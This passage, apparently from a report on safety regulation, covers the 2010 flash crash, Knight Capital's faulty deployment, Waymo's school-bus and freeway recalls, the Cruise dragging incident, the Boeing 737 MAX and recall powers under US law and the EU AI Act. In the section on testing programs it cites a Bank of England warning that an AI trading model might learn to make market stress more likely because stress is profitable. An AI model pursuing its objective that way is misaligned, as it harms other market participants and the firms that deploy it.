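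Cancellation gave sellers their shares back, but the 60 per cent cutoff was arbitrary. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who sold one for $17 did not. Cancellation could also hurt traders who had done nothing wrong. A trader might have bought a share for $10 and sold it for $30 minutes later. If the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the trader would still owe the buyer a share and might have to pay $40 for it.

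Traders who fear that their trades will be cancelled may also hesitate to buy during a crash, when the market most needs buyers. Some told the regulators that the exchanges had chosen the threshold by an opaque process.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group disputed the importance of the selling program. The program's 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and it accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It sold more than half of the contracts while the price was rising.

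These figures are compatible with the joint report, in which about 40,000 of the sales came after the pause. The program could also have had a larger effect than its 5 per cent share suggests. It based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so whenever volume doubled, its share would fall to about 4.5 per cent even as it sold faster. Its sales also took buyers out of the market for good, while many of the other sales were by fast traders passing on contracts they had just bought.

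CME Group had an interest in how the crash was explained, since the crash began on its exchange. It said in 2010 that its safeguards had "operated as designed", which seems to be true. CME Group (2015) went further and said that both it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the joint report, whose account of the crash begins with the sale of futures.

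Kirilenko and colleagues studied high-frequency traders' role in the crash, using records that identified the account behind each trade. They concluded that these traders did not cause it but made it worse. When only a few contracts remained at the best price, the fast traders tended to take them and then place new orders one price step further on. This adds little to price movements on a calm day, but during a fall it uses up the remaining buy orders sooner and costs slower traders more.

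The joint report drew partly on an early version of this research, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Kirilenko and colleagues could not directly measure how much the fast traders' behaviour cost other firms, because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data.

Aldrich and colleagues give more independent support to the joint report. They used every order and cancellation, timed to the millisecond, and built a simulation with two fast traders and one agent representing everyone else. The fast traders sell whenever the price has dropped two steps in a short time, then offer to trade one step lower. The simulation counts a crash if the price moves by more than 5 per cent within about a minute. Aldrich and colleagues ran it 100 times at each setting:

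| Chance that the ordinary agent acts next | Crashes with balanced orders | Crashes with extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 10% | 80 | 92 |
| 1% | 97 | 99 |

The extra selling was modest, with sales making up 54 per cent of the ordinary agent's trades instead of 50. The results suggest that a large sale is more dangerous when ordinary investors have withdrawn. But Aldrich and colleagues wrote the fast traders' rule to represent traders who profit from rapid falls, and do not claim that it accurately describes real firms. The simulation shows that this mechanism could produce a crash, but does not show that it did.

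They also found a reporting delay that broke no rule. Firms that traded a large S&P 500 fund away from the exchanges had 90 seconds to report each trade. As the market fell, some reports were increasingly delayed, and for about three and a half minutes old prices appeared unlabeled beside current ones. The labels appeared when the delay reached 90 seconds, as the rule required. Regulators later cut the limit to 30 seconds and then to 10.

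Aldrich and colleagues leave open whether the old prices frightened traders away or were just a result of heavy trading. They suggest the labels may have helped the market recover. The timing is evidence against this for the E-mini, whose price had steadied about 45 seconds before the labels appeared.

The US government offered another explanation in 2015, when it charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing orders with no intention of trading, to make others believe that many people want to sell. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea did not settle whether he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he did, because his orders were far from the current price, and orders that far away had almost no effect on later prices. According to UC Santa Cruz (2016), they worried that regulators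 would pursue spoofers instead of restructuring the markets.

The best-supported account is therefore that a large sale in a nervous market caused the crash and fast resale made it worse. Sarao broke the law, but the crash can be explained without his orders. The selling program, most of the fast traders and the exchange's safeguards could each pass inspection if examined separately, because much of the harm came from how their rules combined.

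### Knight Capital's faulty deployment

The loss at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, on 1 August 2012 differed in that the firm's system departed from its intended design, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. The firm later prepared code for a trading scheme starting in August 2012. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg, so Knight meant to delete the old function.

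A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers and missed the last one. When orders with the reused signal reached that server, it started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved, so cancellation did little to help the firm.

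Knight had two chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Later, engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to make the same error.

The SEC charged Knight with lacking adequate controls. The agency's market access rule, which it adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and to stop trading that exceeds a preset financial limit, but it does not forbid software errors. Knight had no check comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, and no firm-wide limit that could stop trading automatically. Either might have contained the error even if nobody knew about the old code.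 According to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. The review verified the controls without validating them. It mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and it did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

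Better controls of this kind would probably not have stopped Waddell & Reed's program. Comparing the firm's instructions with the program's trades would have shown no discrepancy, because the firm asked to sell 75,000 contracts and the program sold 75,000. The program also sent its orders in small quantities, and the sale was a genuine hedge for a $75 billion portfolio.

### From pauses to price bands

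In June 2010, the SEC also approved a trial rule that paused trading in an individual stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The pause began only after a trade at the extreme price, so one mistaken trade could trigger it. Later that year, the SEC banned one-cent placeholder bids.

The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the replacement, a set of price bands called "Limit Up-Limit Down" that the agency approved on 31 May 2012. The bands prevent trades outside a set range around a share's recent average price. For a large company, the range was normally 5 per cent either way, and double that just after the market opened. If the price stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stopped for five minutes. The SEC intended the bands to block trades caused by errors or brief shortages of buyers or sellers, and the pauses to let the price adjust when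 a share's value had really changed.

### The failures of 24 August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply, and the bands set off 1,278 trading halts. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these involved 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three halts each. Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold a basket of investments and trade like a share.

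Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This is difficult when shares in the basket have no reliable price. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints a summary by SEC staff, reports that by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had opened only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. Late openings cannot explain all the price swings, because a fund holding only Nasdaq-listed shares was also extremely volatile, and Nasdaq opens electronically at 9:30. Orders to buy and sell funds near the current price were more than 90 per cent below normal. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* adds that investors were again using orders to sell at any price.

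The bands could then delay a recovery. Suppose a fund whose basket is worth $100 reopens at $70 because few buyers are present. With a 10 per cent band, nobody can pay more than $77. Buyers who know what the fund is worth push the price to that ceiling, and trading stops again. Markets Media reports that the bands occasionally stopped a price from recovering after a sharp drop.

A separate safeguard would have paused the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index had fallen by 7 per cent. The largest fund that follows the index fell by 7.8 per cent, but the published index fell by only 5.2 per cent, so the safeguard followed its rule and did not pause the market. The index used prices from each share's main exchange, and for NYSE shares that had not yet opened, it used Friday's closing price, which was three days old.

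The SEC and the exchanges corrected several of these faults. In some cases where a share had no opening trade, they began using the previous day's closing price as the starting point for the band, which the SEC expected to prevent unnecessary pauses. A change in January 2017 required all exchanges to wait for the main exchange to reopen a share after a pause. The SEC also asked the exchanges to align their cancellation rules with the bands, so that trades inside a band would normally stand. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* had proposed the same alignment, which would let buyers know in advance which bargains were unlikely to be cancelled.

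### Testing programs that affect each other

Neither Europe nor the United States certifies trading programs the way regulators certify high-risk medical devices. Since January 2018, EU rules have required trading firms to test their programs away from the live market before using them. Firms must check that a program works with the exchange's systems and will not contribute to disorderly trading. They must also test their systems at twice their recent peak volume, keep a way to cancel all orders at once, and review their controls every year. Exchanges must ask members to self-certify that they have tested their programs.

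US rules are less specific about testing. The market access rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls comply, but no regulator approves the individual programs. The CFTC proposed detailed testing rules for futures traders in 2015 and dropped them in 2020 in favour of broad principles for exchanges.

The European test could catch an error like Knight's if the firm tested the software running on each server. It is less likely to catch a flash crash, because a firm does not have its competitors' programs and can only guess how they will react. Doubling the volume in a test shows whether the system can handle the load, but not whether the volume comes from real buyers.

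AI could make this problem worse. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models could take similar positions and act the same way under stress. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Experiments outside finance make the first concern plausible. Ron and colleagues found that programs written by different AI models often failed on the same inputs.

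Suppose 50 firms each test a model that sells 1 per cent of normal volume when it detects a certain pattern. Each test finds a small, harmless order. If all 50 models detect the pattern in the same minute, they try to sell half of what the market normally trades. A regulator could look for this by running several firms' models together in one simulated market, though firms may be reluctant to hand over programs they regard as trade secrets. An exchange can see all the orders it receives, but only once they arrive, so it still needs trading pauses and price bands even if every member has tested its program well.

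## Road vehicles and aircraft that behaved as designed

A driverless car can legally operate on American roads without anyone outside the company having tested how it drives. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. The standards do not require the car to stop for a school bus, because regulators wrote them assuming that a licensed human would be driving.

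States add some requirements. When Waymo began carrying passengers in Texas, state law required a driverless car to have insurance and a data recorder and to be capable of obeying traffic law. California also requires a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The applicant describes the operating conditions and certifies that it has tested the vehicle and designed it to obey traffic law. The DMV reviews this evidence but has traditionally not tested the car's driving itself.

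A driverless car is usually considered compliant if its equipment meets federal standards and its operator holds any permit the state requires. The specification for how the car should drive is mostly an internal company document.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and wait until the bus driver withdraws the signal. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a school bus but then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

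Two of the software's rules conflicted. One required the car to stay still for a stopped school bus. The other required it to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which in Waymo's design included public buses and school buses. The software of a waiting car could calculate that the car was blocking a priority vehicle, possibly the same bus it had stopped for, and drive on to clear the road.

The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this. In August 2025, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. A change elsewhere in the software had exposed a previously harmless problem, as happened at Knight Capital, except that Waymo's rule was in daily use and Knight's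 old code was supposed to have been removed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new prediction software |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet is running it |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph and then passes a bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October | Waymo's engineers find the cause |
| 30 October | A company safety committee approves an urgent software fix |
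| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to hold a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall with NHTSA |

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The remedy reordered the two rules so that staying still for a school bus took priority over not blocking other vehicles.

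NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a potentially serious error of this kind. In Atlanta, also on 22 September, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped bus. It halted, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. Waymo said its cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. That would reduce the danger, but the law requires drivers to wait partly because a child can step out from behind the bus too late for anyone to brake.

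Waymo left blank both spaces on the recall form for naming a federal safety standard that the product breaches. It reported a safety defect in cars that, as far as the form shows, met every federal standard. But the cars broke state traffic law, so an investigator could not simply record that they complied.

It is harder to say whether the cars met Waymo's own specification, because Waymo has not published it. If the specification ranked the two rules in the wrong order, or did not rank them at all, the fault in the August release was a specification gap. If it ranked them correctly and the programmers made a mistake, the fault was an ordinary bug. The filing fits the first explanation better, because the remedy changed which rule took priority. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo when its cars or remote staff may pass a stopped school bus, and whether the company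 believed this was lawful. The agency presumably did not already have the answers, although thousands of the cars were in service.

An investigator would also want Waymo's test records for the August release. The software might have passed a test in which the car only had to stop for a bus. To find this fault, the test had to last long enough for the software to calculate that the car was in the way.

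### Violations after the fix

Violations continued after the fix. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account of one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The NTSB investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate vehicles.

A bus was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed, and nobody was hurt.

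The reordered rules may have worked here, because the car stopped and did not move until it had an answer. The weak point was the assumption that a remote assistant would answer correctly. Waymo could have specified that the car must stay stopped whenever its sensors detect a possible school bus, whatever the assistant says. That would leave some cars stuck behind broken-down buses, which is probably one reason to ask a person. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

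In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's schools have recorded six.

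Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the rate had dropped sharply, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while NHTSA could count incidents for up to a year afterwards, in a growing fleet. But a fix that worked fully should have left almost no incidents from the same cause, so NHTSA needs to know whether the later ones had other causes, as the one in January seems to have had. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.

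### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had similar trouble with roadworks in 2026. Its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in several separate episodes:

| Date | Events | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Cars in Phoenix passed signs closing a ramp and entered planned work zones |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes |
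| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed |

The first 13 events led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both.

If the software recognised the closed lane but ranked another hazard above it, the car followed a bad rule, as it had with school buses. If the software did not recognise the closure, the fault was in the car's perception, and the rules may have been fine. According to the filing, the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure, but the cars near San Francisco could have had either fault. Waymo addressed both faults by improving recognition, giving construction zones a higher priority, and slowing the car if it might be in one. The company had stopped freeway trips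 in May and began to resume them on 25 June.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless trips on the state's freeways. It considered the cars a hazard because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the system reliably detects construction zones and emergency vehicles and responds properly to them. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in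 its other cities.

Waymo had already tried another fix. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a federal filing about a 6 November software update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The three incidents on 9 November happened after that update, and on 19 November Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that at the end of the month the company was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

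The other recall filed that day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that an officer's instruction still applies when a passing truck blocks their view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

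### Why a good average can hide a defect

Waymo's cars seem to crash much less often than human drivers. In September 2026, the company reported 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 such crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles without a driver.

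An independent comparison supports Waymo's own. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, examined roughly 50 million Waymo miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026). The difference is large enough that the general finding is probably right.

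The school-bus fault hardly affects these totals. A car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count. Even if Waymo's cars had injured children at ten bus stops, its total would have risen from about 185 to 195, and the reduction would have fallen from 82 to 81 per cent. An average over all driving can't reveal a fault in a situation that accounts for very few of the miles.

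The average can also hide differences between places. In the institute's study, Waymo's crash rates were lower than human drivers' by 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but by only 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). The average is also less informative about freeway work zones, because Waymo opened freeway trips to the public only in November 2025 and most of its record comes from ordinary streets.

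The lack of collisions beside school buses is also weak evidence of safety. By the 3/*n* rule for rare harms, 25 passes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 12 per cent per pass.

A city that replaced Waymo's cars with average human drivers would still probably have more injuries, and four of the five other vehicles that passed the bus in Austin did so without a Waymo car going first. But the defect endangers construction workers and children at bus stops, who may gain little from fewer collisions elsewhere. Waymo can also correct the order of the two rules without giving up whatever makes its cars safer in general.

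### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco badly injured a pedestrian while trying to reach a safe place to stop. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that held state permits to carry passengers. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, included a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

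The report gives this sequence:

1. A woman was crossing the road against the signal when a car with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The human driver fled.
2. The Cruise car braked, but hit her at about 19 mph and stopped with her underneath.
3. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car.
4. For a side impact, the design called for the car to pull over out of traffic. It moved off, reached almost 8 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.
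5. It stopped again when the software registered abnormal wheel movement, which it treated as a vehicle fault. One wheel had been spinning against her leg.

Pulling over was specified behaviour, intended to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a further crash. Cruise had reason to want its cars out of the way because San Francisco's fire department had complained for months about driverless cars blocking its crews. The same concern was also a reason for Waymo's rule about priority vehicles.

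The classification of the impact was a perception error. A side camera showed the woman's legs while she was under the car, but the software did not recognise them as part of a person or keep track of them. The injury from the dragging needed both the perception error and the rule:

| What the software detects | Pull over after a side impact | Stay still until a person confirms that nobody is trapped |
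|---|---|---|
| Frontal impact with a pedestrian | Car stays still | Car stays still |
| Side impact, by mistake | Car drags her | Car stays still |

Improving perception would make the dangerous combination rarer, while changing the rule would make the perception error much less harmful. The rule depended on the software correctly detecting where a person was after the car hit them. It is least likely to do so then, because a person under a car is out of view of most of the car's sensors.

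Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, published an analysis in 2024 based on the facts in the company's report, which made no recommendations about safety engineering. Koopman criticised the idea that a car can always reach safety through a standard stopping manoeuvre, since the right action after a crash depends on what has happened to the people involved. He also faulted the car for not slowing before the impact, when a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit. If he is right, the specification had another gap, because it did not treat a nearby accident as a reason for caution.

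Road testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise estimated that a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its fleet had driven only about 5 million miles without a human driver. An engineer could have found the danger without road testing, by asking what would happen if the car moved while someone was underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a crash.

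Cruise's dealings with regulators were a separate failure. The law firm found that staff showed officials a video of the crash without telling them about the dragging, and that poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023. A year later, Cruise admitted that it had sent NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay $500,000.

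### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators examined the Boeing 737 MAX far more closely than any driverless car. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in March 2017 after a process of about five years, and delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing added to meet a certification rule. The FAA requires the force needed to pull back on the controls to increase as the aircraft nears a stall, when the wings lose lift. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and these tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). As a result, the force did not increase as required. MCAS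 corrected this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development:

| | Early design | Certified design |
|---|---|---|
| When it could act | High speed | High and low speed |
| What triggered it | A high angle of attack and a high g-force | A high angle of attack |
| Most it could move the stabiliser each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

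The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight. A pilot could correct the stabiliser with a switch, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading was still high. Two uncorrected activations could move the stabiliser close to its limit.

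Boeing justified the single sensor with a hazard rating. Under FAA guidance, designers rate each possible failure by its worst likely effect, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be:

| Rating | Acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion, and no single failure may cause it |

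Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which allows a system to depend on one sensor. In choosing that rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the controls and correct the stabiliser with their usual switch. If necessary, they would follow an existing emergency procedure to cut off the stabiliser's motor. FAA guidance let Boeing assume that pilots would begin to respond within about four seconds. If that assumption was wrong, the failure could be catastrophic, and the design would not have been acceptable.

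On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight left Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning shook the captain's controls from take-off, and the displays showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered this more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

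Boeing and the FAA responded by reminding pilots of the emergency procedure. In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a design change, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight soon after it left Addis Ababa. The crew cut off the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

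In both crashes, MCAS did what its designers had specified for a high angle-of-attack reading. As at Warsaw, the computer responded correctly to a sensor signal that did not match the aircraft's real situation.

The NTSB examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots' reactions in a September 2019 report. Boeing had tested those reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It had not simulated the failed sensor behind the movement, so the pilots in the test did not face the stall warning or the conflicting displays. The crews in the crashes faced the warning, the displays and the stabiliser movement at once, and did not react as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers account for the combined effect of warnings on pilots. It also asked for better evidence about how pilots behave, including pilots with ordinary training.

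The NTSB did not conclude that Boeing had broken the FAA's guidance on pilot reactions, and its criticism applies to the guidance too. The FAA was partly responsible for the gap in the specification, because a manufacturer could follow the accepted method and still get the wrong rating. The method let the manufacturer assume the pilot response that the rating depended on.

The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It moves the stabiliser only once for each high reading, and only so far that a pilot can still overcome it by pulling back. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator.

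### What Boeing withheld from the FAA

The 737 MAX is a weaker example of a compliant system than its certification would imply, because the FAA did not have all the facts. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. Unaware that MCAS could now act at low speed, the group agreed to leave the system out of its training report, and pilots' manuals did not explain it. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines and victims' families, to settle a criminal charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.

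Boeing also had early evidence against its assumption about reaction times. In 2020, a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and had judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA. One pilot's result was not conclusive, but it was a good reason to run a larger test.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful, but important certification engineers did not. An investigator should therefore ask what each part of the regulator knew, since the people who approved the hazard rating may have been judging the earlier, weaker design.

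At least one feature of the 737 MAX also departed from the certified design. Every aircraft was supposed to have an alert that warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display, and most had not. Boeing discovered this in 2017, planned to correct it in 2020, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to that crash, though nobody can be sure that the alert would have saved the aircraft. The reliance on a single sensor, by contrast, was part of the design that the FAA had approved.

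## Deciding whether to recall, restrict or withdraw a compliant system

Waymo's recalls covered cars that, as far as its filings show, met every federal safety standard. US vehicle law allows this because a vehicle can be recalled either for breaching a standard or for containing "a defect which relates to motor vehicle safety", and the second ground applies even if the vehicle complies with every standard. The laws on medical devices and AI also let authorities act against a compliant product, though each sets its own conditions.

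### The test for a vehicle defect

The main test comes from *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. GM had fitted an optional three-piece wheel to about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years, and some of the wheels broke suddenly. The government ordered GM to notify the owners and, in court, produced statements from 160 owners who reported 436 failures.

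GM argued that owners had overloaded their trucks, often with camper bodies, and that a wheel is defective only if it fails when used within the maker's stated limits. The government's lawyers argued that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever the cause. The court rejected both positions and held that a vehicle or part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. Normal operation includes misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. Failures from age and wear do not count.

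Under this test, the government only has to show that a significant number of failures happened and that wear did not cause them. The maker can then try to prove that owners misused the product in a gross and unforeseeable way. A wheel that collapsed under four times its specified load would probably not be defective. But GM's lawyer had told regulators that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". A plate on each truck also listed a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. The court left the question of whether GM should have foreseen the overloading for trial.

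In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the US District Court for the District of Columbia explained that a "significant number" need only be more than trivial and does not have to be a substantial percentage of the vehicles.

The test is easier to apply to wheels than to software. Everyone agrees that a collapsed wheel has failed, but a car that passes a stopped school bus may be meeting its specification. An investigator then has to judge failure by some other standard, such as traffic law. Stopping for a school bus is clearly part of normal operation, so Waymo would have struggled to argue that its cars had no defect.

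### The FDA's recall classes and powers

The FDA sorts recalls into three classes according to the danger:

| Class | Likely harm | Example from the invented bedside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | It shows normal breathing for a patient who is barely breathing |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | False alarms lead to unnecessary tests |
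| III | Harm is unlikely | The box carries the wrong model number |

A recall's class indicates the level of danger, not the remedy, so even in a Class I recall the maker may leave the device in the hospital and correct its software.

Makers start most recalls themselves. They must generally report a correction or removal to the FDA within ten working days if they made it to reduce a risk to health. If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the maker to stop distributing the device and to tell users to stop using it. After giving the maker a chance to be heard, the FDA can extend the order to a recall. This power depends on the danger the device poses, so the maker of the monitor could not defeat an order by proving that its product passed the accuracy test.

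FDA rules define an ordinary recall more narrowly, as the correction or removal of a product that violates the law. But US law also forbids selling a device that is dangerous when people use it as its label suggests. The monitor's instructions covered all adults, so selling it could be illegal even if it met its technical specification.

### Article 82 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals explicitly with systems that comply and are still dangerous. The European Commission's *Article 82* page gives the text, which works together with Article 79 as follows:

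1. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, has reason to think that an AI system presents a risk. It evaluates the system, including whether it complies with the Act.
2. If the system breaches the Act, the authority orders corrections under Article 79. If a high-risk system complies but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, Article 82 applies.
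3. The authority consults the national body responsible for protecting fundamental rights before it makes this finding.
4. It must then require the company to take "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk, and may set a deadline.
5. The company must correct every affected system that it has supplied in the EU, including those in other countries.
6. The member state immediately informs the Commission and the other member states of the risk, the system's origin and the measures taken.
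7. The Commission consults the countries and companies involved, decides whether the measures are justified and, if necessary, proposes others.

Once an authority has made the finding, it has to act, even if no one has been injured. Article 82 leaves the choice of measure open, so an authority could accept a warning in one case and demand withdrawal in another.

The EU AI Act's *Article 79* takes its definition of a risk from an older product-safety law. Under that law, a product presents a risk if its danger in normal or reasonably foreseeable use goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. Without this limit, the duty to remove the risk would be impossible to meet, since every useful machine carries some risk. The D.C. Circuit applied a similar idea to GM's wheels.

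### Incident reports and corrective action

An authority can act only if it learns of the danger. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to report a serious incident once it has established that the system probably caused it. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, ten days if someone died, or two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

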